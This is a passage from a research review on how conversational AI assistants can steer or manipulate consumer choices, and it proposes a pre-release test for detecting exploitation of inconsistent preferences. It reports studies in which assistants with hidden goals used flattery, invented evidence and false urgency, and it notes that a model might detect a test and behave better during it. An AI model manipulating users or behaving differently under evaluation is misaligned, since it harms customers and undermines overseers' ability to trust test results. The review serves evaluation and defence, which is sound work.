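People with any of the three assistants spent more than those who searched, and people with the steering assistant spent the most, over a euro more on average. Zac and Gal give two reasons in their account of the experiment for the website ProMarket. Amazon's search favours best sellers, while the assistants favoured well-known brands, which tend to cost more. The steering assistant also used slightly warmer language. It asked one customer who wanted a black T-shirt why they wouldn't "invest just a bit more" in something that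 would last longer.

The extra spending did not get people products with higher Amazon user ratings. These ratings are a rough measure of quality, because buyers of a cheap shirt may rate it against what they paid, and some people value a brand for its own sake. With only about 66 people in each group, the exact size of the effect is also uncertain.

Still, the result for the ordinary assistants matters because it shows that a recommender can make people pay more without being told to, just by drawing on a different set of products. The assistants changed what customers saw, and the steering version added ordinary sales talk. These results provide no evidence about inconsistent preferences, because testing for those would require showing people the same shirts and asking about them in different ways.

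### Ratings before and after a conversation

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants three imaginary situations each and recorded what they thought of each option before and after they talked to an AI assistant. About half the participants made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and the rest made emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend.

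The researchers gave each situation four options, one designed to be the best and three designed to be harmful. The harmful trackers, for example, included one over the stated budget, one with a costly subscription, and one with signs of a scam. For the conflict with a friend, the harmful options were to withdraw, vent, or take all the blame.

Participants rated every option from 1 to 10, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and received a summary of the participant's personality. They differed in their instructions:

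- The neutral assistant had to help the user.
- The manipulative assistant had a hidden target. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for moving the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others, and none for the best option.
- The manipulative assistant with tactics had the same target and also a list of psychological techniques, such as urgency, flattery and guilt.

The table shows the average ratings. The neutral assistant had no target, so its figures in the last column are for the option the other two promoted.

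| Decisions | Assistant | Best option, before and after | Target option, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 6.22 → 7.22 | 5.53 → 5.74 |
| Financial | Manipulative | 6.41 → 5.81 | 5.54 → 7.04 |
| Financial | Manipulative with tactics | 6.49 → 5.15 | 5.89 → 7.55 |
| Emotional | Neutral | 7.22 → 8.25 | 6.11 → 5.82 |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 6.88 → 6.71 | 5.75 → 7.19 |
| Emotional | Manipulative with tactics | 7.39 → 7.11 | 5.99 → 6.61 |

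In the financial decisions, people who talked to the manipulative assistants switched from preferring the best option to preferring the target. In the emotional decisions, these assistants hardly lowered people's opinion of the best option. People who talked to the neutral assistant ended up rating it much higher than people who talked to the manipulative ones, mainly because the neutral assistant raised their opinion of it. Much of the harm in the emotional decisions therefore came from the manipulative assistants not giving people the same help.

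Sabour and colleagues also counted how often the top-rated option changed for the worse, which includes moves from one harmful option to another. In the financial decisions, this happened in 28% of cases with the neutral assistant, 61% with the manipulative one and 60% with the one that had tactics. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 13%, 42% and 42%. (The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures for two of the financial groups. These come from its detailed results.)

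The list of tactics added little, perhaps because GPT-4o could already persuade people without it. The assistant with the list mostly used pleasant methods. In financial conversations, 30% of its messages invited the user to imagine enjoying the target, 23% diverted attention from its drawbacks, and 16% presented a drawback as a benefit. About 4% contained invented evidence and 3% created false urgency.

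The study therefore combines false claims, emotional pressure, selective information and plain argument. It can't identify a preference reversal caused by a change in elicitation format, because participants used the same 10-point scale before and after. Participants also judged the options for an imaginary user with a stated budget and needs, so their ratings didn't fully reflect their own preferences. Someone who switched to the overpriced tracker may simply have forgotten the budget.

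### Persuasion that needs no inconsistency

A system can strongly influence people's choices even when their tastes play no part in the decision. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) had people choose between two providers of the same imaginary index fund. One provider took a larger fee from each payment into the fund, and the other took a larger percentage of the final value.

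Suppose someone pays in $100 a month. Provider A takes $2 from each payment and 10% at the end, while provider B takes $8 from each payment and 2.5% at the end. Ignoring growth, each payment leaves the investor with

- A: (100 − 2) × 0.90 = $88.20
- B: (100 − 8) × 0.975 = $89.70

Growth multiplies both amounts equally, so B is better however the market performs. If she paid in $50 a month, A would be better, by $43.20 to $40.95. These fees are invented, but the experiment used the same structure. Choosing the worse provider was therefore a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

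Compared with people who had no advice, people chose the better provider 23.6 percentage points more often when a chatbot promoted it, and 29.3 points less often when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice did not weaken these effects. Human advisers working for commission also shifted choices in both directions, but by less.

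This design isolates advice about a hard calculation. It differs from the case of Ana's coffee machines, where neither answer is wrong and neither conversation contains factual errors.

The strongest evidence on general persuasive power concerns political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat. The models moved them about 13 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did. They beat members of the public by 8.2 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. In a separate test with real money, the models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to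 Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' advantage over human debaters to how much information the models supplied. In their first study, the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Because they limited both at once, the result doesn't show which mattered more, but it is consistent with the models persuading through ordinary argument.

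As with Sabour and colleagues' ratings, the question stayed the same throughout, so these results provide context but aren't evidence that inconsistent preferences were exploited. They do suggest that an operator with a persuasive model may have little need to exploit preference reversals. Switching formats would be more attractive when the operator wants to avoid making checkable claims, or when the customer won't read a 294-word message about a product such as a coffee machine.

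### The experiment that is missing

None of the studies reviewed here let a conversational system choose the elicitation format and then measured what people chose. Li's study comes closest, but its shoppers were simulated and could not be inconsistent. In the experiments with people, the assistants could say almost anything, and the researchers compared one set of instructions with another.

The case that an assistant could profit from Ana's reversal rests on two kinds of evidence. Experiments on gambles and products show that people's rankings depend on which question they are asked, and experiments on chatbots show that people often follow an assistant without noticing that it is steering them. An assistant could plausibly exploit both tendencies together. The size of the effect is unknown, and it could be smaller than in the classic experiments because a customer in conversation can object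 to the question. For example, if the assistant asks Ana what each machine is worth, she can reply that she just wants the one with better coffee.

### Conversations that help people decide

Unlike a price tag or a star rating, dialogue can also expose an inconsistency and help the user resolve it. An honest assistant could tell Ana that she picked A but put a higher price on B, ask whether she would use all the vouchers, and let her reconsider.

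Several of the same experiments support this reply. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot prevented mistakes when it promoted the better fund. Sabour and colleagues' neutral assistant moved people toward the best option in 32% of the financial cases, although it left 28% worse off by the same measure. In Li's simulation, a neutral follow-up question removed almost all the harm from the slanted question but made the conversation longer.

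Users can sometimes change the format themselves. Researchers asked 23 language models to act as travel agents and instructed them to favour sponsored airlines. A majority of the models recommended a flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. A post on the travel blog View from the Wing, *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the models were following instructions and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best. Both points are fair, and the test included no real travellers. But *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated part of the work with twelve models, reports that a short request for a table was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendations. A table lets the traveller evaluate the options jointly instead of receiving a single suggestion. It helps most when she can judge what the columns show, and it could still mislead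 her if they exaggerate differences she would never notice on the flight.

When an assistant helps someone resolve a contradiction, it gets another chance to steer them. It could ask Ana, "You said B is worth more to you, so shall I change your order?" or "You picked A, so is your price for B too high?" Both remarks are accurate, but they prompt her to revise different answers. When Slovic and Lichtenstein's experimenter pressed inconsistent students to reconsider, most gave way, so this kind of prompting can work. An assistant designed to leave the decision to Ana would show her both answers without suggesting which one to change, and would do so whether or not her first answer favoured the shop.

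## How a test before release could detect exploitation

There is no established pre-release test for whether a system exploits inconsistent preferences, but most of the parts exist. Psychologists have for decades compared how people choose when options are presented in different fixed formats, and newer experiments give a chatbot a hidden goal and measure its effect on the people who talk to it. A tester could combine the two methods, but the combined test would still need to be validated.

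*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the closest published precedent for such a test. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to argue for one side of a question, such as whether to support a policy or whether to put money into a stable fund or a risky one. A comparison group read information cards instead. Participants could then give up part of a bonus to back their final answer, so the studies measured behaviour as well as opinion. But everyone answered on the same 0 to 100 scale before and after, and the comparison cards also favoured one side. A test for exploitation of inconsistent preferences has to vary the question format, and it needs a comparison group whose formats don't depend on anyone's goal.

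### Measuring each format on its own

In the first stage, the tester measures how the format affects people's choices without the system involved. Suppose a gambling site has software that decides whether a customer sees the choice screen or the pricing screen. The tester shows people both screens and records which bet they end up with on each. The tester can randomize the order of the screens, as Shubatt and Yang's experiment did with its choice and valuation tasks, so that effects of answering second, such as fatigue, aren't mistaken for effects of the format.

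A control group sees the same screen twice. Suppose 12% of them end up with a different bet the second time, compared with 40% of the people who see two different screens. The 12% is the noise baseline, and the change of format accounts for roughly the other 28 points.

That subtraction assumes answers on the two screens are equally noisy. If people's prices vary much more than their choices, repeating only the choice screen makes the baseline too low. Repeating both screens fixes this but requires more sessions. The repeated questions also have to come late enough that people don't just give their first answer from memory.

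If people change their choices between the two screens hardly more often than they do when they see the same screen twice, the tester can stop, because the system has almost nothing to exploit in these two formats. Otherwise, the tester recruits new people for the next stage, since the first group has already seen both screens.

### Giving the system opposite goals

In the second stage, the system picks the screen, aiming to sell the $-bet to one random group of customers and the P-bet to another. A third group gets random screens.

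The table shows what exploitation would look like if the system used the screen that suits its goal nine times in ten. It is based on the casino's figures, where about 50% of players would end up with the $-bet on the choice screen and 88% on the pricing screen. The numbers in the last column, for the final stage, are invented.

| Group | Saw the pricing screen | Ended up with the $-bet | Wanted the $-bet after seeing both screens |
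|---|---|---|---|
| Goal is to sell the $-bet | 90% | 84% | 66% |
| Random screens | 50% | 69% | 65% |
| Goal is to sell the P-bet | 10% | 54% | 63% |

Four results together would be evidence of exploitation, with each ruling out a different innocent explanation: the screen changes with the goal, customers' choices move toward the goal, the shift is larger than noise would produce, and customers reverse the shift when they see both screens.

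If the system's choice of screen changes with its goal, a house style can't explain the choice. A site that showed everyone the pricing screen, or gave each customer whichever screen she found easier, would use nearly the same mix in both groups, because random assignment makes the groups alike. This result is also the easiest to get. The system picks a screen before the customer answers, so the tester can give it the same customer record twice, with opposite goals, and see whether the screen changes. This tests the system's decisions directly, whereas George and colleagues propose auditing users' behaviour for unusual patterns.

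Li made a similar switch in the test of sponsored questions, sponsoring first one product and then the other while keeping the products and the simulated shopper the same. In 16 of the 40 cases, the sponsored product was also the best one for the shopper, so the slanted question did no harm. A tester who sponsored only one of the products might pick cases like these and miss the problem.

Customers' choices must also change, because a system might adapt the screen to its goal without affecting what anyone chooses. The tester could report that only as an attempt to steer customers. The two groups' choices should also shift in opposite directions, as they do in the table, where one group is 15 points above the random group and the other is 15 points below it. If having any sales goal made the system pushier and its customers more willing to take risks, both groups would take more $-bets than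 the random group.

The noise baseline guards against counting changes of mind that would have happened anyway. These changes mostly cancel out in large groups, and they also occur in the random group, so comparing the groups is usually enough. A strict tester could also calculate the shift that noise would produce if every random switch went the same way. With the figures above, that shift is 12 points, while the goal groups differ by 30. The baseline is no excuse for a system that steers people by picking the noisier screen, because that system still selects the format to suit its goal.

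If customers undo the shift, the system was probably not just helping them see what they wanted. Without this result, the test shows exploitation only by the random-format standard.

The tester can give a chatbot its goal as an instruction, but a recommender may have learned its goal from years of sales data. If it learned to show the pricing screen because that screen earned more, a new instruction won't change its behaviour, and the unchanged screen will look like a harmless default. The tester would have to train two copies of the recommender, one that earns more from $-bets and one that earns more from P-bets.

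The wording of an instruction also matters, as it did in Li's test. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model the same kind of hidden goal with two versions of the instructions. In the first, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the second, they told it not to deceive people or invent facts, which is probably closer to how a respectable company would instruct a sales assistant. In the policy studies, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies with the first version and 8.8% with the second. Yet the two versions often changed people's answers and behaviour by similar amounts. Counting suspicious phrases is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people choose, and it would find nothing on a pricing screen.

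A capable model may also detect the test and behave better than it would with customers. For example, a model might notice that the funds and supplements in Akbulut and colleagues' studies were fictional. Real products and requests copied from ordinary use would make the test harder to detect. The tester can also compare the formats a system picked during the test with those it picks after release. A model that detects a test would probably avoid exploiting people during it, so this problem casts much more doubt on a test that finds no exploitation than on one that finds some.

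### Keeping the facts the same

False or missing information could also influence customers' choices, so the test has to keep the facts the same in every group. On the gambling site, the tester can write both screens, with the same odds and prizes, and let the system choose only which one to show.

Testing a chatbot requires more controls because it writes its own messages. The tester can keep a sheet of verified facts about both options on the screen throughout the conversation and check every claim in the transcript against it. A short quiz at the end shows whether the groups know the same things. If people steered toward one coffee machine know less about the other, missing information may explain part of the shift.

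A test that checks only for false claims can miss exploitation. In Li's test, a language model acting as a judge read 20 of the conversations with slanted questions. It found no factual contradictions and rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although five of the shoppers had ended up clearly worse off by Li's measure. The judge detected the problem only when asked separately whether each conversation had covered the main trade-off between the products, and it found that none had.

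The tester can separate the effects of format and persuasion by adding groups in which the system still picks the format but fixed messages replace its own text. If the shift remains, the format is producing it, and if it disappears, the system was relying on its text. Many chatbots would probably use both format and text, so the shift would shrink but not disappear.

### Letting people revise

In the final stage, each person answers on the screen she hasn't yet seen, learns which bet each answer implies, and decides which bet to keep. The two answers should appear in random order, and the tester shouldn't recommend either. Slovic and Lichtenstein's interviews with inconsistent students suggest that a revision screen that pressures people could produce whatever result its designer expected.

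Even a neutral revision screen may favour the P-bet, because it asks for a choice between two bets. The random group gives a rough estimate of this effect. In the table, its share of $-bets falls by 4 points after revision. The share falls by 18 points in the group steered toward the $-bet and rises by 9 in the group steered toward the P-bet, so the difference between those two groups shrinks from 30 points to 3.

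It also matters which group changes its choice. Suppose the pricing screen helps people notice a prize they had overlooked. People who took the $-bet after seeing that screen would keep it, while people who had seen only the choice screen would switch to it. The difference between the groups would disappear here too, but only the system selling P-bets would have worked against its customers.

If customers keep the bet that the system steered them to, researchers will disagree about what this means. Those who think people construct their preferences can say the steered answer is as much the customer's own as any other, while those who think she had a stable ranking all along may suspect she is defending an answer just because she gave it. Asking her which format represents her better may not help, because people in Ellis and Huang's experiment were poor at judging whether their choices or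 their written instructions would guide an agent more accurately.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares what people say they value in AI responses with what they reward, recommends judging a stated preference by its intended use. The gambling site would use the preference to decide which bet a customer plays. A final answer for real money, given after seeing both screens, suits that use better than a satisfaction score. That answer can't settle the philosophical dispute, so the tester should report the size of the steering and the amount of revision separately rather than as one verdict.

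### How many people the test needs

The usual standard is 80% power with a 5% two-sided test. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of a given size, and a 5% chance of reporting a shift when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of two groups that take the $-bet, the number of people needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

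The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Shares compared | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 95 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many people. With three groups, the test needs 1,155 people to detect a shift of 10 points from the random group, and about 4,680 to detect a shift of 5.

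Comparing the two goal groups with each other takes far fewer people than comparing each with the random group. If one group is 10 points above the random group and the other is 10 points below it, the 20-point difference between them can be tested with 95 people in each. But the tester can't tell from this comparison whether both groups moved or only one did. If the tester requires both to differ from the random group, the chance of passing both comparisons is only about 60% with 385 people in each group. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 515 in each.

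At these sample sizes, there could still be a small shift even if the test detects none. If two groups of 385 each split evenly between the bets, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points either way. With 1,560 in each group, it is about 3.5 points. A shift of 1 point could still be profitable for a large platform, but it would be almost impossible to rule out in a laboratory.

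A result for one product or country may not apply to another. Akbulut and colleagues' model was most effective on financial questions and least effective on health, where one version strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did. Results in India differed reliably from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The nine studies averaged about 374 people per group, so by the formula above, a single study could usually detect a shift of about 10 points but not 5.

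### Do language models reverse their preferences too?

Each test needs thousands of people, so a developer can't repeat it for every new version. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) describes a cheaper alternative, which is to test with simulated users, programs that act as a person would. Studies with real people are the most faithful to actual use, but nobody can repeat one exactly, and each round needs new participants. A simulated user can go through the same session as often as the tester likes. Testers now often use language models as simulated users. For this test, though, the simulated user has to be inconsistent in the same ways as a person.

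A preregistered experiment from 2026 found that language models show the classic preference reversal. It tested four models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) on 28 pairs of a P-bet and a $-bet. In some sessions the models chose between the two bets, and in others they named a selling price for one of them, with no memory from one session to the next. The experiment ran 25,920 sessions, including variations and checks.

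Let *c* be the share of sessions in which a model chose the P-bet, and *v* the chance that it priced the P-bet higher. A randomly selected choice and pair of prices then disagree with probability

*c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*.

The first part is the classic reversal, the second is the opposite reversal, and the difference between them is the format gap. If a model chose the P-bet 80% of the time but priced it higher only 35% of the time, the total would be 59%, of which 52 points would be classic. The table gives averages across the four models for the main version of the questions.

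| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Format gap | 29 points | 20 points |

The total is weak evidence on its own, because a model that answered at random would contradict itself half the time. The format gap is better evidence, because random answers would give a gap of zero. The gaps of 20 and 29 points are also within the range of 14 to 39 points in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with people. The models were seldom inconsistent when one bet was clearly better than the other, so they could make easy comparisons. The experiment's author describes the paper as a work in progress, and the bets differed from the original ones, so the match with people is only approximate.

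The models may also be imitating the research, since they learn from psychology papers, which have described the classic experiments for more than 50 years. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Different summaries reported that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily. The stronger the bias in the summary, the stronger it was in the models' own decisions afterwards. This is weaker evidence about what models absorb in training, because the researchers had told the models to use only the information provided, which invites imitation.

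Another of their experiments used two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The researchers told the models that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The models then tended to favour Tenits, even though anyone would prefer the larger amount, whichever currency they liked.

If imitation explains the reversals, a simulated user might reverse on the textbook bets but not on coffee machines, where it has no famous result to copy. A change of wording could also produce what looks like a reversal. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) found that a minor change to a prompt often flipped a model's preferred option, and that models tend to stay consistent with their earlier answers within one chat. A tester should therefore try several wordings of each question and check whether the reversal persists when the simulated user can remember its earlier answers, as a real user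 can.

### Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

Research on nudges, which are small changes in how options appear, gives reasons for doubt. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) adapted a game in which players choose between baskets of hidden prizes and pay to look inside them. The table uses figures from a news report on the research, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026).

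| Nudge | People who followed it | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One basket offered as the default | 88% | 99–100% for several models |
| Highlighting that pointed to a worse choice | 57% | 83–100% for most models |
| A suggestion late in the game | 25% | 7–13% for some models |

No single correction would make the models respond as people do, because some reacted too much to defaults and others too little to late suggestions. Models with more reasoning sometimes came closer to people, but not reliably. Dolan reports an estimate that they could also cost 30 to 100 times as much to run, which removes much of the reason for using them. In an earlier version of the research, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), Cherep, Maes and Singh showed models examples of how people had played. Some models then searched the baskets more as people do, but they remained too sensitive to nudges.

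Results are even less consistent for shopping decisions. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 17 models and 30 people chose between pairs of products, some with added messages such as "This product is a best seller!" The messages raised people's chance of picking a product by 9.9 percentage points. The effect on models ranged from −4.0 to +37.2 points, and nine of the 17 were affected less than people were. Seeing a product first made one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, 89 points more likely to pick it, compared with 4 points for people. The human figures are rough because there were only 30 participants, and the models were shopping for a user, not simulating one. Still, whether a system passes a simulated test could depend on which model acts as the customer.

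A system could learn tricks that work only on simulated users. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh study changes in presentation that influence AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. A developer who tuned a sales assistant on simulated customers might end up with formats that steer simulated customers but not real ones. Tests on simulated customers would also miss formats that steer only people.

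Simulated users also converse differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers in 165 customer-service tasks with 31 language models playing the same customers. On a scale from 0 to 100 for resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The models were too cooperative and seldom objected when the system made an error, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. A simulated customer would probably just answer a pricing question that a real one might object to.

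Some customers are also harder to simulate than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A test that relied on simulation could miss steering that mainly affects these groups.

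Simulated users therefore don't resemble real people closely enough to show how far a system would move people, or whether they would undo the shift. They are better suited to checking whether the system's format changes with its goal, because that is a question about the system. Even this check can mislead, since Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often in Akbulut and colleagues' simulated conversations than in those with real people. If the format changes with the goal in simulation, the developer has good reason to test people next, but finding no change is much less informative. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) similarly treats simulation in interface testing as support for early decisions, not as a replacement for studies of people.

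Before relying on a simulator, a tester can run the first stage on it with new pairs of ordinary products that people have also answered questions about. The simulator would be useful for deciding which designs to test on people if it shows reversals on the same pairs as people do, and of similar size, but not if it shows them only on P-bets and $-bets.

### Personal data and months of use

In a laboratory test, the system usually has no records on the participants. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Clara, a system without customer records could increase the share of people who buy the $-bet by only 5 percentage points over random screens, while a system with records could increase it by 15. The laboratory test would need about 1,530 people in each group to detect the 5-point increase, but only 160 to detect the 15-point increase.

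Volunteers could let the system use their real purchase histories, though people willing to do this may not be typical customers. The system could also learn about participants over several sessions, but these may not provide enough data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that estimates of what a particular person values reproduced poorly when they came from a short history. A test that relies on short histories would also understate what a system could do with years of data. Because the individual estimates are unreliable, there is reason to report results for groups and not to label individual participants as exploited.

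The effects of long-term use are harder to reproduce in a test. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study each had one conversation with the model, of at least five exchanges. *The AI Remembers You but the Governance Audit Doesn't* (2026), a forum post, objects that such studies don't cover systems that remember what they learned about a person in earlier conversations. The effect could grow over several months as the system learns which formats work on each customer, or as customers come to like what it sells them. It could also fade as customers learn to distrust the pricing screen.

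A three-month trial could track the shift week by week, but some participants would drop out. If a third did, a group would have to start with about 580 people to end with 385. Those who felt manipulated might leave first, which would make the system look less harmful than it was, so the tester should compare dropout rates between the groups. The developer may also have replaced the version under test by the time the trial ends.

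A platform could cover some of this after release by continuing to give random formats to a small share of its users. On a site with a million users a day, 1% would be 10,000 people, usually enough to detect a shift of about 1.5 percentage points in a single day, with real personal data and real purchases. The comparison would show that the system's formats sell more of what the operator wants to sell. But the operator has only one goal in ordinary use, so the tester would still need the version with the opposite goal to find out whether the system picks those formats because they sell more of it.

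## What developers and regulators check now

Google DeepMind tests its most capable models for manipulation before release, and European law bans some manipulative uses of AI. Neither is likely to catch a gambling site that shows Ana the pricing screen because that screen sells more $-bets. Google's tests measure whether a model can talk people into something, and the strictest legal ban applies only where the harm is significant.

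### Google's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its rules for managing severe risks from its models. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a later version of those rules, sets a single threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could use the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and so cause severe harm beyond what would be expected without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory because the research is at an early stage.

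A shop that sells a few more expensive coffee machines falls far below this threshold. The 2026 version also introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. That tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that might undermine human control, but not manipulation.

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions only if they have become capable enough to cast doubt on the earlier assessment. A shop that builds an assistant on one of these models could therefore rewrite the assistant's instructions every week without triggering a new assessment.

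### What Google measured in people

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of these assessments. The company recruited 610 people in Britain through the online platform Prolific. Some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Others read cards with common arguments for or against the same position. The researchers measured changes in participants' opinions and checked whether participants would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

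Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but did not differ reliably from each other. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not close even to the lower "alert" level that would prompt a closer look. But the study had 421 people in the chatbot condition and 189 in the card condition, so it could easily have missed a difference of less than 10 percentage points between the models.

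The newer model also used manipulative tactics more often than the older one, even in simulated conversations where its only instruction was to help the user decide. Google found no evidence that this made it more effective.

Akbulut and colleagues extended this work to the 10,101 people in their nine studies. The table compares people who read cards with people who talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive them. The "switched sides" columns cover only people who began on the opposite side from the one the cards or the model promoted.

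| Topic | Switched sides, cards | Switched sides, model | Committed money, cards | Committed money, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 12% | 15% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 52% | 60% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 10% | 10% |

The model changed many more minds than the cards did on finance and policy, but the difference in money was reliable only for finance. Even that result is hard to interpret, because people staked their bonus on whichever mix of funds they had chosen. It may show that talking to the model made them more confident in their choice, whether or not they had moved toward the model's goal.

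Some of the switching could also be decision noise, since a move from 48 to 52 on the 100-point scale counts as a switch if it matches the goal. The studies can't show how much, because everyone who answered twice saw material that favoured one side.

More importantly, the studies never changed the answer format, so they could not detect a reversal like Ana's. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes exploiting people's cognitive biases, which could cover her case. But they treat nudging as separate from manipulation, and nudging may describe the pricing screen better.

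They also searched the policy conversations for eight verbal tactics, such as false urgency, but a question can be slanted without using any of them. The language model used for the search was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on harder ones. It would therefore be unreliable on borderline cases even if someone added slanted questions as a ninth tactic.

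### Other developers and outside testers

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks it tracks before release. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. These steps can restrict harmful uses, but they do not measure how a model changes people's choices. xAI does assess harmful manipulation. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups manipulation with cybersecurity and weapons risks, as a capability that people could use for good or ill.

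In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, outside researchers Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation when asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied on the extreme topics, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, even though the researchers didn't try to bypass its safeguards. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested had attempted persuasion in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

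This result is consistent with Google's own assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, because a model can be willing to persuade without being unusually good at it. But neither test reveals much about a shopping assistant. A model that refuses to promote extremism may well follow a shop's instruction to ask customers for a price before asking which product they want.

### Auditing recommendations without users

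A tester can also examine a system's recommendations without involving users. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues did this in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), using a method called ChoiceEval. They defined nine groups of questions, such as those a budget-conscious or health-focused customer might ask, and used GPT-4o to write 23 questions for each group on each of ten topics. In March 2025 they put all 2,070 questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, starting a new chat each time. GPT-4o then extracted the top five recommendations from each answer five times, and the researchers kept the five names that came up most often.

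The table shows each model's favourite for some of the topics, and how often it appeared among the five.

| Topic | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | Samsung, 91% | Samsung, 97% | Samsung, 100% |
| Electric cars | Tesla, 91% | Tesla, 92% | Tesla, 89% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 64% | Marriott, 77% | Marriott, 43% |
| Weekend trips | Asheville, 31% | Portland, 28% | Paris, 51% |

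Across all ten topics, the favourite appeared in 70% to 76% of answers, depending on the model. Rienecker and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't adapt enough to the customer. But a leading brand might reasonably appear in most lists of five. Samsung, for example, sells cheap and expensive phones, so it could suit both budget-conscious customers and those who want the newest technology.

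They also measured whether models favoured American companies and places. For each kind of customer, they counted the recommendations from the United States, *n*(US), and from Europe, *n*(Europe), and calculated

log[(*n*(US) + 0.5) / (*n*(Europe) + 0.5)].

Adding 0.5 avoids dividing by zero when a model recommends nothing from Europe. A score of 0 means that the two regions appear equally often. GPT averaged 1.17 for hotel chains, so it recommended American chains about three times as often as European ones. For weekend trips, Gemini averaged 3.86, or about 47 American cities for every European one. DeepSeek averaged −1.00 for the same trips, so it recommended European cities nearly three times as often as American ones.

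A score of 0 isn't necessarily fair, though. GPT recommended American laptops about 140 times as often as European ones, but Europe has few large laptop makers. Rienecker and colleagues therefore compared some results with outside data. The ten best-selling running-shoe brands include four from the United States, three from Europe and three from Asia, but the models mostly recommended American ones. The comparison for weekend trips is less convincing, because it uses the cities that international travellers visit most. Eight of the top ten are in Asia, and few people in Europe or America would fly there for a weekend.

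ChoiceEval can show that a model favours a brand, but not whether anyone buys it as a result. It would also miss the exploitation of inconsistent preferences, because it reduces every answer to a list of five names. The list doesn't record whether the model displayed the products in a table, described them one at a time, or ended with a single pick. An assistant that switched between these formats to help a sponsor could get the same score as one that didn't. A tester could adapt the method by recording the format of each answer, then repeating the questions with a different sponsor.

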